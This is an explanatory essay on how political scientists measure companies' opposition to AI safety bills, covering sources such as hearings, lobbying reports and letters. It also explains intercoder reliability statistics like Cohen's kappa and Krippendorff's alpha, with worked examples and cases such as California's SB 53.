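# Measuring industry opposition to technology safety rules: sources, coding and reliability

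## What researchers try to measure: position, intensity and influence

Companies often oppose rules meant to make their products safer, and political scientists try to measure how strongly. They use transcripts of hearings, the reports that lobbyists must file, letters to legislators and comments sent to government agencies. Researchers sort these documents into categories such as "supports" and "opposes", turn the categories into numbers, and use the numbers to compare companies or to ask whether the rules that industry opposed most strongly came out weaker. They developed most of these methods in studies of climate, labour, workplace and transport safety. Studies of opposition to artificial intelligence (AI) rules are newer, and most date from 2025 and 2026.

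"How hard they fight" covers several quantities, which are easy to confuse. An invented case helps to keep them apart.

### One bill and four firms

Suppose a bill before the US Congress would require developers of the largest AI models to test them for dangerous capabilities before release and to report serious incidents to a federal agency within three days. Four companies would have to comply.

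- Alder sends its policy director to a committee hearing. She says the company opposes the bill unless Congress lengthens the reporting deadline to fifteen days.
- Birch reports $2 million of lobbying for the quarter and lists the bill among the matters its lobbyists raised. It states no position anywhere.
- Cedar adds its name to a trade association's letter, next to forty other companies, urging Congress to reject the bill. It does nothing else.
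- Dogwood says nothing.

An organisation's position is whether it supports, opposes or is neutral on a bill or rule. Alder and Cedar oppose this bill. Birch's position is unknown rather than neutral, because its lobbyists may be trying to defeat the bill, soften it or pass it. Dogwood's position is also unknown, and firms like it are a persistent problem for researchers because they leave nothing to code.

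Strength of opposition is how far an organisation's stated demands go, from small amendments to outright rejection. Alder asks for twelve more days, while Cedar rejects the whole bill. Cedar is therefore much the stronger opponent by this measure, even though it may have done no more than send one email agreeing to the use of its name.

Lobbying effort is the money, staff, appearances and letters an organisation devotes to its case. Birch is far ahead on this measure, though its $2 million covers everything it lobbied on that quarter, and the bill's share could be small.

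Writers on lobbying often use "intensity" to mean either effort or strength without saying which. *Budgets and the timing, intensity, and composition of interest group lobbying*, a paper on US state legislatures, treats intensity as a property of lobbying expenditures, so there it means effort. In everyday speech, "intense opposition" suggests something closer to strength. The choice affects how the four firms rank. Birch comes first by spending, but Cedar comes first when the firms are ranked by what they demand. Birch can't be included in that second ranking because nobody knows what it wants.

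Influence is the change in a rule that would not have happened without the lobbying. Suppose the final law sets the deadline at fifteen days, exactly as Alder asked. But the federal agency may already have told the bill's sponsor that it could not handle reports on a three-day schedule. To know Alder's influence, a researcher would have to know what the deadline would have been if Alder had not lobbied.

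It is just as easy to miss influence that a group did have. If the bill passes unchanged, Cedar's letter looks like a failure, yet it may have prevented an amendment that would have doubled the penalties. Dür (2008), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, uses the term counteractive lobbying for efforts to hold off opponents, which leave no visible gain. He also warns against inferring influence from the amount of activity. Groups may lobby little because officials gave way in advance, or lobby a great deal mainly to show their members that they are busy.

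Even Dogwood could have affected the bill without lobbying. The sponsor may have set the size threshold just above Dogwood's models for fear that the company would otherwise build its next data centre abroad. This is usually called structural power, and it counts as influence under Dür's definition, which requires only a causal link between what an actor wants and what happens. Under the narrower definition, which requires lobbying, Dogwood has no influence, although the rule suits it.

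Real cases have the same gap between a demand and its cause. SB 53, which became California's law on the most powerful AI models in 2025, lost a good deal of its force on the way through the legislature. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis of the bill, lists the cuts. Legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030, raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, and lowered the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. According to the analysis, they did this "to address opposition concerns". That is unusually direct evidence, and it still does not settle who moved what. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, told the committee that the amendments came out of work with "stakeholders including the administration", and Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed Wiener's previous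 AI safety bill, SB 1047, the year before. Some of the cuts may have been the price of the governor's signature, whatever the trade associations wanted. (The associations may also have lobbied the governor, which would put their influence back into the story by another door.)

### Where opposition leaves a record

Researchers mostly work from four kinds of document. Hearings produce transcripts and lists of witnesses. At the SB 53 hearing in September 2025 (CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2025), the chair allowed two witnesses on each side, with two minutes each. Everyone else could give only a name, an organisation and a position, so the spoken record for most organisations is one sentence long.

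Lobbying reports are the periodic filings that US law requires from registered lobbyists and their employers. They are good evidence of effort but poor evidence of position, because federal law does not require anyone to disclose which side they lobbied for (Hall, Basseches and colleagues 2024, *CHORUS*). Most states do not either. Birch could therefore spend $2 million on lobbying without its position appearing in these reports.

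Letters to legislators usually state a side. The California Chamber of Commerce headed its coalition letter on SB 1047 with the word "OPPOSE", followed by the date of the bill version its signers had read (CalChamber, 2024).

The last kind of record is the comments people send to agencies, either after a law passes or without any new law. Under the US notice-and-comment procedure, an agency publishes a proposed rule and must consider the written comments it receives. The docket, a public file for that proceeding, holds both the proposal and the comments. Agencies also ask for comments before proposing anything. A single organisation can therefore appear in several places on related questions. For example, the notes to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Newsom Letter SB 1047* cite comments the Chamber had sent to a federal agency about AI models whose weights anyone can download.

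Whatever the source, the usual unit of data is one organisation's position on one bill or docket. In CHORUS, a dataset of positions taken in 17 state legislatures, Hall and colleagues define interest groups as the organisations that lobbied or testified, policies as the bills, and preferences as the positions the organisations stated. Each row records an organisation, a bill and the organisation's position on it.

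Hall and colleagues' simple measure reduces shades of opinion to one number, so it records "support with amendments" as support. A dataset built the same way would record Alder, with its twelve days, as an opponent no different from Cedar. The unit also leaves open how to count Cedar's letter, which has forty-one signatures. A researcher may enter it as one position (the association's) or as forty-one. If the rows are then added up, the second choice makes this one letter outweigh all the hearing witnesses combined.

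A recorded position can also become outdated when a bill is amended. The committee analysis of SB 53 cautions that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions after amendments that had gone into print only the week before. A row that reads "opposes SB 53" may therefore describe an earlier version of the bill than the one the committee voted on.

### Coders and codebooks

A coder decides what goes in each row by reading documents and assigning them to categories. The coder is a person or, these days, a program, and follows a written set of instructions called a codebook. For the invented bill, one instruction might be to mark an organisation as opposed if it asks legislators to vote no or says that it opposes the bill unless amended. A second might be to grade the demand as 1 for changes to dates or wording, 2 for removing a requirement, or 3 for rejecting the bill. Alder's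 testimony becomes "oppose, 1" and Cedar's letter becomes "oppose, 3".

Most of the work in coding is deciding how to treat cases that the first draft of the codebook did not foresee. Two such cases came up at the hearing on SB 53. The CalChamber representative described the group as "opposed unless amended". A speaker for the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, then said only that she aligned her comments with those of the other associations. A coder working from the transcript would probably record the Chamber of Progress as opposed unless amended, but the committee's analysis lists it as opposed outright.

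OpenAI's position is harder to code. CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*, a short guide to the bill, lists the company among the opponents, but the committee's summary does not include it among its five opposing groups. Gizmodo's *California Lawmakers Once Again Challenge Newsom's Tech Ties with AI Bill* reports that OpenAI had signalled its opposition to the regulations California was pursuing without naming SB 53, which may explain the difference. Two rules for deciding whether this counts as a position on SB 53 are defensible. Counting only statements that name the bill gives cleaner data but misses a real opponent. Also counting statements that clearly refer to the bill would include OpenAI, but it leaves more to each coder's judgement.

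### Reliable is not the same as valid

Because these measurements depend heavily on judgement, researchers check their reliability, which is roughly whether measuring the same thing again gives the same result. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, divide reliability into stability, reproducibility and accuracy. Stability means that one coder gives the same letter the same code on two occasions, such as in March and in June.

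The check that published studies most often report is intercoder reliability, the degree to which coders working independently give the same documents the same codes. Independence matters because coders who discuss each case as they go will agree even if the codebook is poor. Hayes and Krippendorff add that other teams should be able to find similar coders, since a codebook that works only for the person who wrote it has not really been tested. Researchers express the result as a score, and the better scores, such as Krippendorff's alpha, correct for the agreement expected by chance.

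Hayes and Krippendorff call this same test "reproducibility". Other writers use the word more broadly, to mean whether another team, following the published procedure, gets the same data. This includes everything before the coding starts, such as which hearings the team searched and whether it kept letters that arrived late. The broader sense is useful because two coders can agree perfectly on a set of documents that no other team could assemble again.

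A measure is valid if it captures what it is named after. Krippendorff, in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, notes that unreliable data make valid conclusions less likely. Reliable data do not guarantee valid conclusions, though, as lobbying money shows. Suppose a researcher defines "opposition to AI safety rules" as the dollars reported by every company that lists a safety bill in its lobbying reports. Any two coders will copy the same figure from the same form, so agreement will be close to perfect, and another team could quickly rebuild the dataset. But Birch may have spent its $2 million trying to get the bill passed. At the SB 53 hearing, a lobbyist for Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spoke in support of the bill. Coders who treated all lobbying as opposition would have agreed with each other and wrongly counted Anthropic as an opponent.

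Validity has no score comparable to those for reliability. According to the textbook chapter *Validation*, researchers can measure reliability but have to build an argument for validity, one check at a time. This may be part of why papers report reliability more readily than they defend validity.

### Why "industry" is not one actor

In 2026, organisations in the same industry disagree about AI rules often enough that assuming they share a position, as researchers often do, would make a dataset unreliable. In July the Massachusetts Senate passed a provision that would require independent reviews of the catastrophic risks posed by leading developers' models at least every 120 days. The House version lacks this provision, and the two chambers were still negotiating in early December, according to Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI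 evals*. Anthropic called the proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country", as Ryan (2026) reports in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*. OpenAI argued that the reviews would delay models useful for cyber defence. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that Google also disagreed with Anthropic.

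OpenAI wanted states to follow Illinois, where an outside auditor checks once a year whether a developer is keeping to its own safety guidelines and making the disclosures the law requires. So the company opposes one safety rule and recommends another, and a dataset that codes it as "against regulation" leaves out the recommendation.

Trade associations make a company's position even harder to identify, because they speak for members who may disagree. In September 2026 the Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Google, OpenAI and Nvidia, sent a letter urging Congress to strip three bills on chip exports from the annual defence bill. It said its membership was "aligned" against them. Anthropic, then a member, supported all three and quit over the letter, as Axios reported in *Scoop* (2026). A coder who had credited the association's position to each member would have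 recorded Anthropic as opposing bills that it supported. Membership alone is much weaker evidence of a company's position than a signature, such as Cedar's, and a codebook should record the two separately.

Some firms want safety rules, but that alone doesn't show how strict they want the rules to be. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 while saying that it would prefer a federal standard, and praised the bill for relying on disclosure where SB 1047 had imposed technical mandates. In October 2026 the company was circulating its own federal bill. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026) reports that the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*,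 judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival proposal in Congress, and argued that it might make dangerous releases harder to stop than they already are. Anthropic would be coded as supporting a federal safety law, but a scale that grades only the strength of opposition would miss Hashim's objection that a company can also weaken regulation by supporting a mild version of it.

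## Agreement between coders and how it is calculated

Two people who apply the same codebook to the same letters will not always choose the same codes. Researchers have dozens of formulas for measuring how well the two match, and these can give very different scores for the same data. According to *Liberal-Conservative Hierachies of Reliability Estimators* (2024), Krippendorff's alpha dominates in communication research and Cohen's kappa in other fields. Many studies also report the plain percentage of agreement, which, unlike alpha and kappa, does not correct for matches that would occur by chance.

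### Percent agreement, kappa and alpha

Percent agreement is the share of documents to which two coders gave the same code. Suppose Iris and Paul both read the same 100 letters about a hypothetical AI testing bill and mark each one "opposes" or "does not". If their codes match on 90 letters, percent agreement is 90%.

Coders would match on some letters by chance. If Iris and Paul each coded 100 letters by tossing a coin, they would match on about 50. If each marked 90 letters as opposed at random, they would match on about 82, so 90 matches would be only slightly better than chance. Hayes and Krippendorff also point out that coders find it harder to agree when a codebook has more categories, so percentages from different codebooks are not comparable. They add that zero percent agreement has no useful meaning, because people working independently almost never disagree on everything.

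Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, takes out the matches that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

The agreement expected by chance depends on how often each coder uses each category. If Iris and Paul each mark 90% of the letters as "opposes", their expected agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 for "opposes" plus 0.1 × 0.1 for "does not", or 0.82. If their observed agreement is 0.90, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44.

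Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, gives its general form:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

With two coders and two categories, observed disagreement is the share of letters on which the coders differ. Expected disagreement is the chance that two codes differ when drawn at random, without replacement, from all the codes the two coders gave. Alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, so it is 1 when the coders never disagree and 0 when they disagree as often as expected by chance. In one of Krippendorff's examples, two observers match on six items out of ten, and alpha is only 0.095.

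Krippendorff's alpha estimates chance agreement from both coders' codes pooled together, whereas Cohen's kappa uses how often each coder chose each category. The difference matters when one coder is consistently stricter. Say Iris and Paul both mark 50 letters as opposed, both mark 30 as not opposed, and disagree on 20. If the disagreements split ten each way, kappa is 0.58. If Iris marked all 20 as opposed and Paul marked none of them, kappa rises to 0.60, even though the coders now differ systematically. Alpha is 0.59 in both cases. Hayes and Krippendorff object to kappa partly for this reason, since a systematic difference between coders is evidence of unreliability and should not raise the score. Kappa in its original form also works only for two coders and unordered categories, while alpha works for any number of coders, even if some skipped some documents. When two coders use the categories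 at similar rates, the two scores are nearly identical.

### The same 90% can score 0.45 or 0.80

Suppose Iris and Paul code two piles of 100 letters. Opponents wrote almost all of the letters in one pile and half of those in the other.

| | Lopsided pile | Even pile |
|---|---|---|
| Both mark "opposes" | 85 | 45 |
| Both mark "does not" | 5 | 45 |
| Only Iris marks "opposes" | 5 | 5 |
| Only Paul marks "opposes" | 5 | 5 |
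| Percent agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.45 | 0.80 |

Two coders who each code 100 letters produce 200 codes. If 180 of these are "opposes" and 20 are "does not", the chance that two codes drawn at random without replacement will differ is 2 × 180 × 20 ÷ (200 × 199), or 0.181. If the coders disagree on 10 of the 100 letters, Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − 0.10 ÷ 0.181, about 0.45. With the same number of disagreements but 100 codes of each kind, the chance of a mismatch is 0.503 and alpha is 1 − 0.10 ÷ 0.503, about 0.80.

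Lopsided data lower the score because less disagreement is expected by chance. When nine codes in ten are the same, two drawn at random seldom differ, so ten real disagreements are more than half of what chance would produce. The coders also did poorly on the rarer code. In the lopsided pile, at least one coder marked 15 letters "does not", and they agreed on only five of those. In the even pile, they agreed on 45 of 55 such letters.

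Alpha can also change sharply with a few coding decisions when nearly all the letters take the same position. If Iris and Paul had agreed that three of the disputed letters did not oppose the bill, percent agreement would have risen only from 90% to 93%, but alpha would have risen from 0.45 to 0.66. Such one-sided sets are common in studies of industry letters, because a trade association's campaign against a bill produces little except opposition.

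### Gwet's objection and Krippendorff's reply

Many statisticians think a score of 0.45 is wrong for two coders who match on 90 letters. Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, gives a more extreme example, in which two raters judge whether each of 125 people has some trait. They agree that 118 people have it and disagree about the other seven. Percent agreement is 94%, but Scott's pi, a close relative of alpha, is about −0.03, slightly worse than chance.

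Gwet blames the way these formulas estimate chance agreement. He shows that if two raters are equally accurate on both categories, their percent agreement does not depend on how common the trait is, but kappa and pi fall as the trait becomes very common or very rare. In his view, chance agreement arises only when at least one rater guesses, and raters guess only some of the time. He estimates how often they guess from how the codes are split between the categories, taking an even split as a sign of much guessing and a lopsided one as a sign of little. With p as the share of codes in one category, his estimate of chance agreement is 2p(1 − p). His score, AC1, is about 0.94 for the 125 people. For Iris and Paul it is 0.88 on the lopsided pile and 0.80 on the even one, whereas kappa and alpha are higher on the even pile.

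*Assumptions behind intercoder reliability indices* (Zhao, Liu and Deng, 2013) listed 13 paradoxes and nine abnormalities in the common agreement scores. In one example, two doctors test the same 1,000 people for a rare disease. Each doctor finds one case, but not the same one, so they agree on 998 people and alpha is just below zero. In his best-known reply, Krippendorff accepted the arithmetic but denied that there was a paradox. He wrote that a test on which two doctors never agree that somebody is ill is "totally unreliable indeed", and that nobody should treat patients based on it.

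Gwet (2013) calls this argument demagogic in a blog post, *The Paradoxes of Agreement Coefficients*. He answers that a score of agreement should measure agreement, and that finding out whether a test can detect a disease takes a different experiment. He also reverses the example. If the disease is very common and each doctor finds only one healthy person in 1,000, the scores are just as low, so he concludes that they have little to do with the quality of the test. This conclusion is weak, because two doctors who never agree on who is healthy have the same problem as two who never agree on who is sick.

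Iris and Paul's results for both piles are roughly what we would expect if each of them, working alone, judged 95% of letters correctly. The coders were equally careful both times, as Gwet would insist, but half of the letters in the even pile really oppose the bill, compared with about 95% in the lopsided pile. Only about five letters in the lopsided pile really don't oppose it. Iris marks nearly all of those "does not", but she also misreads about five of the 95 opponents. So about half of her "does not" letters in that pile come from opponents, compared with one in twenty in the even pile.

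How much this matters depends on the research question. An estimate of the share of letters that oppose the bill would be about 90% when the truth is 95%, which may be tolerable. But a researcher studying companies that depart from their industry's position would have a list in which half the names are wrong, and the low alpha is a fair warning of that. Krippendorff's argument is therefore stronger for this kind of research, because the score is supposed to describe the data, not how careful the coders were. Gwet is right, though, that a low alpha doesn't prove careless coding when most letters fall into one category.

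The dispute is partly about what "intercoder reliability" means. *Do not force agreement* (2016), a rejoinder to Krippendorff, accuses him of arbitrarily redefining the term, which he had once treated as a synonym for agreement. The dispute continues, and *Liberal-Conservative Hierachies of Reliability Estimators* reports that since 2013 more and more authors have complained about the results that kappa and alpha produce. Researchers don't have to settle it if they publish the four counts for each yes-or-no code, as in the table above, because readers can then calculate any of these scores themselves.

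### Graded scales

Agreement on a strength-of-opposition scale needs a different calculation because some disagreements are worse than others. On the invented codebook's scale, 1 means changes to dates or wording, 2 means removing a requirement and 3 means rejecting the bill. If Iris gives a letter a 2 and Paul gives it a 3, they nearly agree, but if one gives it a 1 and the other a 3, at least one of them has badly misread it.

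Nominal alpha, the version for unordered categories, treats one-step and two-step mismatches the same. Ordinal alpha weights each mismatch by the square of the distance between the two grades. That distance is the number of times the coders used the two grades and any grade between them, minus half the number of times they used the two grades themselves. If the coders used all three grades equally often, a two-step mismatch weighs four times as much as a one-step mismatch.

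The choice between nominal and ordinal alpha can make a large difference. If Iris and Paul grade 60 letters from 1 to 3, use each grade equally often and disagree on 12 letters, nominal alpha is 0.70 whichever grades they disagree on. Ordinal alpha is 0.85 if half the disagreements are between 1 and 2 and half between 2 and 3, but 0.41 if all 12 are between 1 and 3.

Hayes and Krippendorff show the same effect with five observers who rated how newspaper articles portrayed a political challenger, from "sure loser" (0) to "likely winner" (3). Most disagreements were one step apart. Ordinal alpha was 0.76, and it would have been 0.48 if the ratings had been treated as unordered categories.

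Ordinal alpha can be high even if coders often confuse grades 1 and 2, as long as they never confuse either with 3. Any finding about companies that want a requirement removed would then depend on a distinction the coders can't make reliably. A nominal score for grades 1 and 2 alone would show the problem. Researchers should also choose the version of alpha before calculating it. Krippendorff applies four versions to one small dataset and gets 0.743 for unordered categories, 0.815 for ranks, 0.849 for evenly spaced numbers and 0.797 for ratios, so a team that tried them all and reported the highest could raise its score by about 0.1 without coding any better.

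### How high is high enough

Researchers usually look for an alpha of at least 0.80 and accept scores between 0.667 and 0.80 for tentative conclusions. These thresholds are conventions, and no calculation shows that data become trustworthy at 0.80. Krippendorff, whose 1980 textbook made both figures popular, was cautious about the lower one from the start and later described even 0.80 as a low standard.

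Other conventions are looser, and Halpin (2024) collects several in *Inter-Coder Agreement in Qualitative Coding*, a guide for health researchers. Some authors want at least 0.80 to 0.90, some want 0.80 on 95% of the codes, and on a much-cited scale from 1977 anything from 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate". Iris and Paul's 0.45 on the lopsided pile is therefore moderate agreement on the 1977 scale, though under other conventions their data would be unusable. Halpin advises setting the threshold according to the purpose of the study, and setting it higher where the results could directly affect people.

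Percent agreement can be a poor guide to whether an item passes these thresholds. In *Assessing Questionable and Responsible Research Practices in Psychology Master's Theses*, coders double-coded 70 theses, and alpha was between 0.84 and 1 on nearly every item. Two items fell short. The coders agreed 83% of the time on whether a thesis reported an effect size, but alpha was 0.66. They agreed exactly only 46% of the time on the number of results bearing on the main hypothesis, yet alpha was slightly higher, at 0.68, because this version of the formula gives credit for numbers that are close.

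Alpha is also an estimate from a sample of documents, and another sample would give a somewhat different value. Hayes and Krippendorff measure this uncertainty by bootstrapping. They draw pairs of judgements at random from the data, recalculate alpha, and repeat the process 10,000 times. For the newspaper articles, 95% of the results lay between 0.71 and 0.81. They put the probability that the true value was below 0.70 at about 1%, and the probability that it was below 0.80 at about 95%, so it very probably lies between these two customary thresholds. Their sample had 40 articles, which for many lobbying datasets would be as many as a small team could code twice.

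Agreement thresholds also don't distinguish random errors from systematic ones. Reidsma and Carletta (2008) tested the 0.8 cut-off for data that people code to train software. In their simulations, agreement scores predicted the software's success poorly. Software could learn well from data with low agreement if the coders' mistakes were random, and badly from data with high agreement if the few disagreements followed a pattern. The same concern applies to lobbying letters, since a coder who always reads "opposed unless amended" as neutral does more damage than one who makes random mistakes.

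### What pushes a score up

Teams can raise their agreement score without improving their data, often without meaning to. The easiest way is to test on easy documents. Some letters have the word "OPPOSE" in the heading, as CalChamber's letter on SB 1047 did, and no coder gets them wrong. Suppose 60 of the 100 letters in a test sample are like that, and the coders match on 70% of the remaining 40. Their agreement on the sample is 88%. If only 20% of the letters in the whole archive have such a heading, agreement across the archive would be 76%. If both codes are equally common, alpha would be 0.76 for the sample but 0.52 for the archive. This is why Hayes and Krippendorff want the test documents to be a random sample of the material, or close to one. They also want the documents to be independent of each other. Thirty copies of one form letter are not independent, because coders who agree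 on how to code the first copy will match on the other twenty-nine.

When one code is rare, a random sample may contain only two or three examples of it, such as letters that don't oppose the bill. A team can add more of these letters to the test but should report doing so, because an alpha from the enriched sample no longer describes agreement across the whole archive.

Training coders together also raises scores, but this is harder to notice. If Iris and Paul decide in conversation that "we align our comments with the previous speaker" counts as opposition, they will agree on every such case, but another team that has only the written codebook will not know the rule. Krippendorff counts thorough but undocumented training among the practices that make agreement look better than it is, along with choosing coders who are close acquaintances or who have a stake in the result. Training is fine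 if everything the coders learn is written into the codebook. Halpin argues that a team interested only in whether its own members agree should not calculate these scores, because the scores create an illusion of rigour.

The most misleading practice is to calculate agreement after discussion. If Iris and Paul settled their ten disputed letters in discussion and then reported perfect agreement, the score would show only that they can reach a compromise. Halpin points out that in such meetings coders may trade concessions, or the more senior coder may simply get the last word. Discussion is a good way to produce the final data, as long as the score is calculated from the codes assigned beforehand.

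Teams often code a set of letters, calculate alpha, discuss their disagreements, revise the codebook and repeat the process until alpha passes the threshold. Each round needs new letters, because agreement on letters the coders have already discussed partly reflects their memory of the discussion.

A low agreement score doesn't always mean the coding was bad. Baden, Boxman-Shabtai and colleagues argue in *Meaning multiplicity and valid disagreement in textual measurement* that some texts are ambiguous and that two readers can validly disagree about them. Lobbyists have reason to write such texts. OpenAI's criticism of California's plans, for example, did not name SB 53, and two competent coders could read it differently. Forcing a single answer would raise the score but hide the ambiguity, which is itself worth recording, so a separate code for ambiguous positions may be better.

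### What coding errors do to findings

Even a respectable agreement score leaves errors in the data, and they do not necessarily cancel out. Suppose a researcher compares letters from AI developers with letters from hospitals that use AI, and 60% of the developers' letters and 20% of the hospitals' letters actually oppose the bill. The coders correctly identify 90% of the letters that oppose it and 80% of those that do not. They would then record opposition in 62% of the developers' letters and 34% of the hospitals', which shrinks the gap from 40 percentage points to 28.

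Out of 100 developers' letters, the coders correctly mark 54 of the 60 opponents and wrongly mark 8 of the 40 others as opponents, for a total of 62. Out of 100 hospital letters, they correctly mark 18 of the 20 opponents and wrongly mark 16 of the 80 others, for a total of 34. Measured opposition is therefore almost right for developers (62% against a true 60%) but far too high for hospitals (34% against a true 20%), which shrinks the gap between them from 40 points to 28.

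The measured gap is the true gap multiplied by 0.7, which is the catch rate (0.9) plus the clearing rate (0.8) minus 1. Two coders who made these errors independently would have an alpha of about 0.50 on the developers' letters and 0.35 on the hospitals', so readers of the reliability report would have some warning.

The customary thresholds for alpha also imply how much coding errors shrink the measured gap between groups. The amounts below hold if the two coders make independent mistakes, are equally accurate on both codes, and work on items split evenly between those codes. At an alpha of 0.80, a coder is wrong about 5% of the time and the gap shrinks by about 11%. At 0.667, a coder is wrong about 9% of the time and the gap shrinks by about 18%. Smaller gaps are harder to distinguish from chance, so unreliable coding also calls for more data. *Enhancing Replicability and Reproducibility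 in Observational-Coding Research* gives formulas for converting a reliability score into a target sample size.

Errors that shrink a real gap at least make the estimate conservative. Errors can also create a gap where none exists, if coders misread one group more often than another. Suppose half of the developers and half of the hospitals oppose the bill. The hospitals write plainly, and coders judge 95% of their letters correctly. The developers hedge, so coders identify only 60% of the opponents among them, though they still judge 95% of the rest correctly. The hospitals come out at 50% opposed and the developers at about 33%, and a researcher could easily conclude that developers are more moderate. This is a realistic risk, because companies with experienced lobbyists may well hedge more than others. A single alpha for the whole dataset would not reveal the problem, but separate scores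 for each group might.

In *The Unreliability of Measures of Intercoder Reliability*, Grimmer, King and Superti (2015) criticise the usual way of handling disagreement between coders. Researchers improve their coding until the agreement score reaches an arbitrary threshold, settle the remaining disagreements arbitrarily and then ignore them in the analysis. They show that this can severely bias estimates.

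Researchers can instead correct for the errors. With the rates above, the researcher subtracts the 20% false-alarm rate from each measured share and divides by 0.7, which turns 62% back into 60% and 34% back into 20%. *Automated Content Misclassification* argues that researchers who let software classify texts must make such corrections, and that publishing error rates is not enough. The arithmetic is the same for human coders. But nobody can know the catch rate without a set of documents whose correct codes are beyond dispute, and such a set rarely exists for lobbying letters. A team can approximate one by having several experienced readers study a small sample slowly, or by asking some of the organisations what their position was.

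### The manifesto test

Political scientists have run this kind of check on one of their most widely used datasets, the Comparative Manifesto Project, which covers parties' election programmes. Its coders divide each programme into short statements, assign each statement to a policy category, and combine the categories into scores. The most widely used score places a party from left to right. Coding lobbying letters with the codebook is the same kind of work on a smaller scale.

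The project grew out of a research group that began collecting programmes in 1979. According to *Manifesto Coding Instructions* (Volkens, 2002), each member was at first responsible for their own data, and the group relied on intensive discussion to keep the coding reliable. Later the project hired coders, who worked from a handbook that included a training test. But almost every programme had only one coder, so agreement between coders could not be calculated from the published data.

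In *Coder Reliability and Misclassification in the Human Coding of Party Manifestos*, Mikhaylov, Laver and Benoit (2011) asked trained volunteers to code the same sample texts online, using manifestos provided by the Comparative Manifesto Project. They compared the volunteers' codes with each other to measure the reliability of the coders and the individual categories, and with the project's own "gold standard" codes to measure accuracy. From the second comparison, they estimated how often coders assigned statements from each category to a different one, then examined how these errors affected the left-right scale.

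They concluded that misclassification was "a serious and systemic problem" in the dataset and in the way the project produced it, and that the project should greatly simplify its categories. The gold standard was also produced by human coders, so a volunteer who departed from it was not necessarily wrong, and unpaid volunteers may have taken less care than the project's hired staff. Even so, the main difficulty is that when only one person codes each document, users of the dataset cannot tell how large the errors are. Any lobbying dataset built by a single researcher has the same weakness.

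Three of the same researchers later tried a different remedy. Benoit, Conway and colleagues (2016), in *Crowd-sourced Text Analysis*, gave political texts to large numbers of online workers without special training and obtained results comparable to those of experts. Because many people read the same text, the researchers could measure disagreement, and another team could recruit a new crowd to repeat the work. This method seems best suited to simple questions, such as whether a letter asks legislators to vote no. Grading how much an amendment would weaken a bill takes more knowledge of the bill than an untrained worker is likely to have.

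### What to publish so that others can repeat the coding

To repeat the work, another team needs the documents, or at least an exact account of how the first team found them, including the dockets or hearings, the search terms and dates, and how it handled late or duplicate letters. It also needs the codebook the coders actually used. Halpin recommends an audit trail for every change to the codebook. This matters because a team that adds a rule after letter 200 may never apply it to letters 1 to 199.

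Researchers should also publish information about their coders. Krippendorff asks them to be able to pass on any preparatory training, any understandings the coders came to share while developing the project, and the qualifications for which the coders were chosen. A dataset may still be good if its only coders wrote the codebook, but readers should be told that they did.

Studies often leave out the most useful item, which is each coder's original codes from before any discussion, shown next to the final ones. With these, readers can calculate whichever score they trust, check for bias towards one group, and see which letters the coders disagreed on. Krippendorff's alpha applies to one variable at a time, so a team should report separate scores for position and for strength of opposition, along with the version of alpha and the method for drawing the test sample. An average over all variables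 would have hidden the two items with weak agreement in the study of master's theses.

*Achieving Transparency, Traceability, and Readability with Human-Coded Data* (Edgell, Lachapelle and Maerz, 2024) addresses these three goals for political science generally. In a dataset of lobbying positions, traceability would mean that each row points to the letter, and preferably the sentence, that justifies its code. A reader who doubts that a company opposed a bill could then check the text instead of recoding the archive. Mikhaylov and colleagues put their replication data in a public archive in 2011, so others can rerun their analysis of the manifesto coders.

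The software used to calculate alpha is also worth reporting, because it can contain errors. *K-Alpha Calculator* is a free web tool for calculating alpha. In October 2026, Abdullah, Munir and colleagues reported in *Comment on "K-Alpha Calculator"* that version 2.0 miscalculated alpha for ratio scales whenever the lowest value on the scale was not 1. They noticed the error while one of them was developing another reliability program, then confirmed it against Hayes and Krippendorff's published program and in the tool's source code. If a study names its software and version and includes the raw codes, readers can find and correct such a mistake in minutes.

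## Testimony and positions recorded by legislatures

When a legislative committee holds a hearing on a bill, it usually records who came and which side they took. Researchers can use these records with little coding of their own, because each organisation already has a label such as "for" or "against". A committee clerk, a lobbyist or the witness may have chosen that label, and none of them works from a researcher's codebook.

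### What a hearing leaves behind

The simplest record is a witness list. The Texas Legislature's *Witness List* (2025) for SB 1964, a bill on AI in government, groups people under "for" and "on" and separates those who spoke from those who only registered. In Texas, a witness "on" a bill discusses it without taking a side, as the trade association TechNet did for SB 1964. Colorado's committee staff instead write a summary with one sentence per witness, giving their name, organisation and position. Some legislatures also publish transcripts, recordings or written testimony.

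Illinois uses witness slips, which anyone can file online. The form, the Illinois General Assembly's *Executive Create Witness Slip* (2026), has fields for the filer's name, business, position and the group they represent, if any. Filers can choose oral testimony, written testimony or "Record Of Appearance Only", which lets them register a position without giving reasons.

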